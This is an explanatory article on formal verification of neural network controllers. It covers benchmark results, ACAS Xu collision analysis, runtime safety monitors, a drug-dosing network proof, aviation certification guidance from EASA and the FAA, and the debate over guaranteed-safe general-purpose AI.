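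The growing excess was a problem in several benchmarks. In one, a controller balances a pole on a cart and makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA could prove the property only after each side of the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its length, leaving about 2.6% of the original volume. In another, a spacecraft docking benchmark, the motion looked stable in simulations, but the set CORA computed "explodes over time", and no tool solved the benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the benchmark's nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

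Training the controller for robustness made it much faster to verify. In a task where a robot has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of inputs.

The timing of the controller matters too. Three tools proved that a pendulum is safe when its controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The same controller failed under immrax's assumption that the network reacts continuously.

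The controllers had at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers, making them much smaller than many networks that tools can verify in isolation. The benchmarks and nearly all the results were the same as in 2025.

### Collisions in an early ACAS Xu prototype

Each of the ACAS Xu properties discussed earlier concerns a single decision. The third requires a turn in certain head-on encounters, but not that the turn prevent a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters, in which the system gives new advice every second.

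They worked backwards from every possible near collision, defined as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. For each small group of such states, they calculated which states could have led there one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier states to check whether they would have given the advice needed for that step, and repeated the process from the states that remained. The system can fail if a chain of these states leads back beyond its range of 60,760 feet, and is safe otherwise.

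The method rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the networks receive them, which keeps the number of cases finite. Each step backwards is then exact for the system with rounded inputs, so the method avoids the overestimate that accumulates in forward analysis. It works for networks of any design because it only needs to run them, but the number of grid points makes it impractical for more than a few inputs.

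The assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the ownship turned immediately and exactly as advised, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran still found near collisions, usually within a minute, and confirmed them on the original networks without rounding the inputs. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

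The safety proof covers speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft using the system. It took 32 minutes and involved checking 3.7 million cases. The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. At 964 feet per second, a near collision is possible in the original system.

For comparison, they simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch averaged about 17 near collisions. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained none. In the near collisions that did occur in these vertical simulations, the ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second, so simulation alone would have suggested that a fast ownship was safe.

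### Safety without a time limit

A car has to keep its distance for the whole trip, so a proof that covers only five seconds is not enough. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), solve this without following the control loop step by step. They start from a rule stating which actions are safe in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule stays safe indefinitely. They then verify that the network obeys the rule.

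Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to match the other car's speed, so the state is safe if the gap is more than 10 metres. The controller makes one decision a second, and the gap is now 25 metres. If the car coasts, the gap will be 15 metres a second later, more than the 10 it needs. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the gap will be 14 metres, but the car will then need 14.4. The rule therefore permits coasting and forbids this acceleration. Since every permitted action leads to another safe state, a network that obeys the rule can run indefinitely without a collision.

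The verifier only has to examine a single decision from every safe state, so errors can't build up over time. However, the rule contains squared terms, and most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues approximate these terms with straight lines, run an ordinary verifier, and check exactly whether any counterexamples it finds are real.

The method was applied to eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, with up to 270 ReLU units. When the intruder flew level, two networks were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one encounter, a network switched from advising a climb to advising a descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, even the two networks that were safe against a level intruder had counterexamples.

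Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because unlikely winds could make it fail.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

If a network breaks the rule or is too large to verify, a monitor can still enforce the rule while the system runs. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the rule permits the network's output. If it doesn't, a simpler controller takes over. In the example, the monitor would reject the acceleration and the simpler controller would brake.

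The engineer then doesn't have to prove anything about the network, but does have to prove that the simpler controller is safe from every state in which it might take over, and that the monitor always acts early enough. The proof must allow for the time needed to measure, calculate and apply the brakes. If braking starts half a second late, the car closes another 5 metres, so the gap must be more than 15 metres instead of 10. The monitor could then no longer permit coasting from 25 metres. The programs for the monitor, the simpler controller and the switch between them also need verification.

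The guarantee no longer holds if one of its assumptions is wrong. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared and need 16.7 metres to stop. A monitor designed for dry brakes and no delay would let the car coast to a gap of 15 metres, and the car would then collide even though every program worked as proved.

If a monitor uses the same sensor as the network, a sensor error can affect both. If the camera system misses a pedestrian, for example, the monitor has no data on which to reject the network's command to keep driving. Giving the monitor a separate sensor, such as radar, reduces this risk. A detector for unfamiliar inputs can also trigger the handover, but such detectors miss many of these inputs, as the benchmarks discussed earlier showed.

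In some states no safe action remains, for example when another car cuts in closer than the braking distance. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its simpler controller needs a manoeuvre that it can safely continue. Larger margins make such emergencies rarer, but the monitor will interrupt the network more often. Teuber and colleagues suggest using their lists of unsafe regions to design fallback controllers, which would help limit interruptions to the places where the network fails.

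### A proof for a drug-dosing network

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof about a network with a proof about the system it controls. The network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its blood concentration is too high and may fail to cure the infection if it is too low. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units.

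The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, however many doses the patient receives. In the researchers' model of the body, each dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which its effect declines. The network has to satisfy one condition for every current concentration up to the limit:

current concentration + peak rise from the next dose ≤ limit.

If the interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak, all earlier doses have peaked by the time the next one is given, and their contribution can only fall. So if the limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 12, a next dose that adds at most 8 at its peak keeps the total within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies.

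The peak rise is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear in the network's output, and the verifier Marabou can check it. Rocq checks the argument about repeated doses. The specification language Vehicle translates the same condition for both programs, which reduces the risk that they use different versions of it. The proof covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, with temperatures and white blood cell counts in stated ranges.

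Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an assumption, without a record it could check, so an error in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the whole proof. Sirman and colleagues plan to add such records and note that similar links already exist between other solvers and proof assistants.

The model of the body is also very simple. It treats the body as a single well-mixed volume and assumes that patients take the drug by mouth, although hospitals usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. Someone has to enter the rates at which a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug as constants, and the proof may not hold if these are wrong or change during treatment. The proof also assumes that the network always receives the exact drug concentration. In the formal theorem, any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is left out of the later totals, so the guarantee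 fully applies only to patients who start with none.

Sirman and colleagues trained the network on data from 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. The theorem rules out only overdoses, so a network that gave every patient almost no vancomycin could also satisfy it.

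## What safety-critical approval asks for

Before a network can take on a safety-critical task, a regulator usually has to accept the evidence for it. Aviation is a good example because its guidance directly covers performance on new inputs, stability and robustness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper, which is guidance rather than law, lists objectives for applicants and suggests evidence for each.

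EASA limits Issue 02 to systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. It doesn't accept networks that go on learning in service, so the weights used in flight are the ones the applicant verified. It also restricts how critical the network's task may be. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, EASA will at first accept no machine learning in components graded A or B.

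### Generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 asks the applicant for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap, G, is the difference between a network's error during development and its expected error in operation. A bound on it has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random choice of training data. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for instance, there is a chance of more than 95% that the two errors differ by less than one percentage point.

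EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory:

G < √((d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of training samples and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the network's design is. It is the largest number of inputs that networks of that design can label in every possible way using two labels.

Suppose n is 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, and δ is 0.05. The bound is 0.11 if d is 100, and 0.64 if d is 10,000, which is modest for a neural network. In the second case, a two-category classifier with no training errors could be wrong on up to 64% of new inputs, which is worse than guessing. Lowering this bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion samples. EASA judges that such bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data", though it expects that tighter ones may become usable.

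In the meantime, it suggests bounds that depend on a separate test set instead of the network's flexibility. For n independent test inputs and confidence 1 − δ, a standard bound on how far the true error rate exceeds the measured one is √(log(1/δ) / (2n)). With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the difference is at most 1.2 percentage points, however large the network. The applicant needs a large test set that shares no data with the training set, and may need a fresh one after using the results to improve the network.

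Objective LM-14 then requires the applicant to check the promised bound against the test results. Like all the statistical bounds discussed earlier, this bound limits the average error for one distribution of inputs and can't be used to tell which inputs will produce the errors.

### Stability and robustness

EASA distinguishes stability, which concerns ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise, from robustness, which concerns adverse conditions. Objective LM-12 requires the applicant to verify stability over the whole operational design domain, including edge cases, where one condition is near its limit, and corner cases, where several are. The applicant chooses the acceptable limits, but the size of the disturbances must be representative of the domain. This requirement partly answers Khlaaf and Ryan's objection that the neighbourhoods used in verification are arbitrary.

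EASA asks for tests of the network's general performance that cover every pair of operating conditions. These tests can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, as in the earlier example of night, a wet road and a dirty lens. The stability requirement is stricter because it covers the whole domain. It is also much harder to meet, because a finite set of tests leaves gaps that nobody can fill with proofs for a camera network.

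For Objective LM-13, which covers robustness, EASA expects test cases with conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs. It calls formal methods a promising way to meet this objective, but says they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". This is fair for image networks, where most proofs concern small changes to individual pictures. It is too pessimistic for networks with few inputs, because verifiers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks and of small controllers over much of their operating range.

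EASA also suggests using an exact solver to find adversarial inputs and then retraining the network on them. This can make failures harder to find, but De Palma's comparison showed that it may leave the network almost impossible to certify.

### The network that runs on the aircraft

EASA distinguishes the trained model, which is the network that training produces, from the inference model, which is the program that runs on the aircraft. To get from one to the other, engineers may convert the network to another file format, change its number format or replace a calculation with a faster one. Objective IMP-06 requires the applicant to list the properties that these steps must preserve and to verify that no step has degraded them.

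For this objective, EASA expects specific methods such as formal verification to be necessary. An applicant could, for example, use a verifier to prove that the outputs of the two models never differ by more than a stated tolerance. Running both models on the test set is easier, but it compares them only at those inputs.

Separate objectives require the applicant to repeat the stability and robustness checks on the inference model and to analyse differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer. EASA notes that graphics processors will need their own guidance, partly because they don't always process operations in the same order. The order affects rounding, so the tolerances EASA asks for should allow for the resulting differences.

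### What EASA's research project found

EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. The project's consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells a formal verification tool. It studied three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and replacing the ACAS Xu table with networks. Its *MLEAP Final Report* of May 2024 presents the results.

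The consortium computed several kinds of generalisation bound. The bounds for moderately sized networks were precise enough to give some confidence that performance on the test set would persist, but those for deep networks were inconclusive. The consortium warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that looks better by such a measure may do worse on new inputs. Since a bound may not be enough, it recommends adding simulations, statistical tests, conformal prediction and an analysis of the errors.

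Error analysis matters for damage detection, for example, where the target was 95% accuracy. A system could meet that target while missing nearly all lightning damage, if such damage is rare enough.

On robustness and stability, the consortium agrees with EASA that most properties that can be verified today are local, except where a network has few enough inputs for a global proof. It considers formal methods suitable for stability and for determining which states a system can reach. Statistical methods suit stability and the average behaviour of the training process, but they can't give the strong guarantees needed for reachability. Human assessment and field trials give less confidence, and the consortium would consider relying on them only for low-criticality applications. It recommends combining the methods.

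The consortium had less success with the data. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but none of the methods it tested could isolate any of them. Experts still have to interpret the results. This is a serious gap because a generalisation bound is useful only if the test data resemble the inputs the network receives in service.

EASA (2024) used early findings from MLEAP in Issue 02 and intended the final report to support its rulemaking. In an earlier project, EASA and Collins Aerospace had tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings for maintenance on the ground. They used the methods to check that the network was stable, robust and behaved as intended. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes this work and concludes that the tools needed to scale better.

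### Airbus's stress-prediction networks as a test case

Airbus's networks for predicting stresses in an aircraft structure show what such evidence could look like. Maintenance schedules are often based on the assumption that every aircraft in a fleet has undergone similar stresses. Estimating the stresses in each aircraft would let operators replace its parts when they need replacing. Simulating the stresses takes too long for routine use, so Airbus trained networks to imitate the simulation. Each network has two hidden layers of 165 units.

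Ducoffe and colleagues checked the stability property described earlier, which allows every load to vary by up to 5%, at 1,000 test inputs. They first used PGD to search for counterexamples. Where PGD found none, they used CROWN to try to prove stability, and then ran an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programs on the inputs CROWN left undecided.

| Result | Trained for 2 passes | Trained for 500 passes |
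|---|---|---|
| Refuted by PGD | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the exact verifier | 4 | 23 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the exact verifier alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The combination was 16 times as fast as the exact verifier alone for one network and about three times as fast for the other. For the network trained longer, the last 23 inputs took 307 of the 320 seconds. Longer training did not improve stability.

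The 1,000 inputs follow the distribution of the training data, and Ducoffe and colleagues consider them representative of the operating domain. If the inputs were drawn independently, the proofs also support an estimate for all inputs from that distribution. The briefly trained network was stable at 55.8% of the 1,000, so we can say with 95% confidence that it is stable at between about 53% and 59% of all such inputs. If the verifier had proved stability at all 1,000, up to about 0.3% of inputs could still be unstable. That would be strong evidence for LM-12, but it wouldn't establish stability over the whole domain.

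A stable network can still be inaccurate, so to meet LM-04, Airbus would also have to compare the network's predictions with correct ones. EASA normally prefers real test data, but for networks that imitate a simulation, it allows a test set produced entirely by an accurate simulator. The generalisation bound would then cover the difference between the network and the simulator, so engineers would need separate evidence that the simulator predicts the stresses in real aircraft.

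The 5% limit comes from Airbus's structural experts. Since more than 44% of the inputs failed, Ducoffe and colleagues are working on training that rewards stability, and they suggest investigating looser limits. A looser limit would need a structural justification, because small errors in stress can cause large errors in the estimated life of a part. For example, if fatigue life falls with the fifth power of stress, a stress estimate that is 5% too low makes the estimated life 29% too long.

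In maintenance, unlike in flight control, there is time to check each input. The three stages took less than a third of a second per input on average, so an operator could verify stability for the loads each aircraft actually experienced and keep the conservative schedule wherever the proof failed. Ducoffe and colleagues did not test this, but it would make local proofs much more useful, because the operator would no longer have to generalise from a sample of inputs to the rest of the domain.

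### Matching the evidence to the objectives

No single method fully meets any of these objectives. In the table, exact verification covers as much of the domain as a complete verifier can handle.

| Objective | Testing | Local certificates | Exact verification | Monitoring in service | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (LM-04, LM-14) | Bounds the average error for the tested distribution | Little direct support | Can compare the network with a reference, if one exists in formal terms | Can reveal falling performance or changing inputs | Whether the test data represent service |
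| Stability over the whole domain (LM-12) | Checks samples of expected noise and combinations of conditions | Prove stability around the chosen inputs | Can cover large ranges if there are few inputs | Can check that an input lies in the verified range | Size of the disturbances; whether the chosen inputs are enough |
| Robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13) | Finds failures in fog, in snow and under attack | Cover changes that have a formula, such as brightness | Finds counterexamples or proves that the stated set has none | Can reject some unfamiliar inputs and trigger a fallback | Whether the models of weather are realistic; which conditions nobody considered |
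| Preserved properties (IMP-06) | Compares the two models at the test inputs | Carry over if they allow for rounding | Can prove that small networks agree within a tolerance | Can catch implausible outputs | Which properties to preserve, and with what tolerance |

The last column has an entry in every row because each proof or test starts from a choice that it can't justify. A verifier can prove that a network tolerates a 5% change in its inputs, but engineers have to show that 5% is the right figure, based on the sensors, the operating records and the consequences of an error.

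### From guidance to rules

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. The assurance required would depend on how much authority a system has and how it affects safety, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A second proposal will connect these specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. In November 2025, Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned date for this second proposal.

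Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal. The rules were therefore not yet in force, and applicants still had to agree with EASA case by case on how to apply its guidance.

On 3 June 2026, EASA also published a draft of the next version of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be absent during the operation. EASA's announcement doesn't mention formal methods, so it doesn't show whether the agency still considers them limited to local evaluations.

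The wider scope makes that view more important, because if nobody is present to notice a bad recommendation, more of the safety case has to depend on the network or on an automatic monitor. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) advises regulators to ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

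### The American approach and a joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe how Collins obtained agreement on a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot makes the decision, and the function has grade D. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA then wrote an issue paper recording how this evidence could satisfy the existing requirements.

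The agreement is a precedent for low-risk advice, but it doesn't show that the same evidence would be enough for a network that steers an aircraft. The network was only one part of a larger program, but the FAA made no concession for that.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has said it expects evidence of several characteristics, including the model's precision, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to changes in the input and the completeness of its data. A Lipschitz constant directly limits sensitivity, so a certificate based on one should be good evidence for that characteristic. The FAA also expects evidence of the model's behaviour outside its operating domain, where such a certificate may not apply.

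European and American standards bodies are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first version will cover only grades C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on how developers build a network and doesn't cover the finished product enough. The concern is reasonable, because a careful development process can still produce a network with adversarial examples. But tests of the finished product can't cover every input, so regulators will probably want both kinds of evidence.

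Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026. In its June slides, ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the publication date as the end of that year.

### Standards for robustness, cars and medical devices

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, edited by Numalis, covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview, and Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers the use of formal methods. The MLEAP consortium points out that ISO/IEC documents tend to use "robustness" for both ordinary and adverse inputs, whereas EASA treats stability as a separate property. An applicant who cites a robustness result under the ISO/IEC definition therefore has to state which of EASA's objectives it supports.

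For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO 22440, a related document that covers AI in safety functions more generally, was still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA. The draft includes an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools. EASA also addresses tool qualification. A tool may not need it if engineers check its output fully and independently, but does if they rely on the output without such a check. By that reasoning, a verifier that writes proofs for another program to check should be easier to accept than one whose answers an applicant has to trust.

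The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, can authorise retraining in advance. In December 2024, it finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A proof about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones, so for a network like the one that doses vancomycin, the plan would have to include repeating the proof after every retraining.

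### Could guarantees extend to general-purpose AI?

All these approvals concern systems with a defined task and a stated operating domain. A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that answers questions and writes programs, has neither. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that formal guarantees could still be possible for such systems. They propose three components:

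- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not

The vancomycin proof has this structure on a small scale. Its world model describes how a dose changes the drug's concentration, its specification is a limit on that concentration, and two programs prove that the network's doses keep the concentration within the limit.

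The best argument for the proposal is that a guarantee about an action does not require a proof about the whole network. A large AI system could propose a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof before anyone carried out the plan. The size of the network would then matter much less. The monitors and fallback controllers described earlier rely on the same principle. Better AI could also help write world models and find proofs.

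In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. He also argues that the AI threats of greatest concern are too complex to model, and that the measurements such models need would be very hard to collect. For instance, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of its effects on the human body accurate enough to rely on. Even the proof for vancomycin, a familiar drug, depends on a much simplified model of the body.

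Supporters can reply that engineers have never had perfect models. Bridges and aircraft are safe because engineers know roughly how wrong their models are and add margins. A world model can likewise include uncertainty, and a monitor can stop the system when observations contradict the model. This reply is strongest where people have long experience of the model's errors. It is much weaker for a new kind of system acting in a society that reacts to it, because nobody knows how large the margins should be.

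Safety requirements are also hard to specify formally. If no formula describes "contains a pedestrian", we are unlikely to find one for "this advice will not harm anyone". A formal specification is more feasible when people can define the harm in terms of what happens inside a computer. For example, a verifier can prove that a program written by an AI system never reads memory outside its permitted range. That proof relies on a model of the programming language and the processor, not a model of society. Even a complete set of such proofs would not establish how people will use the program.
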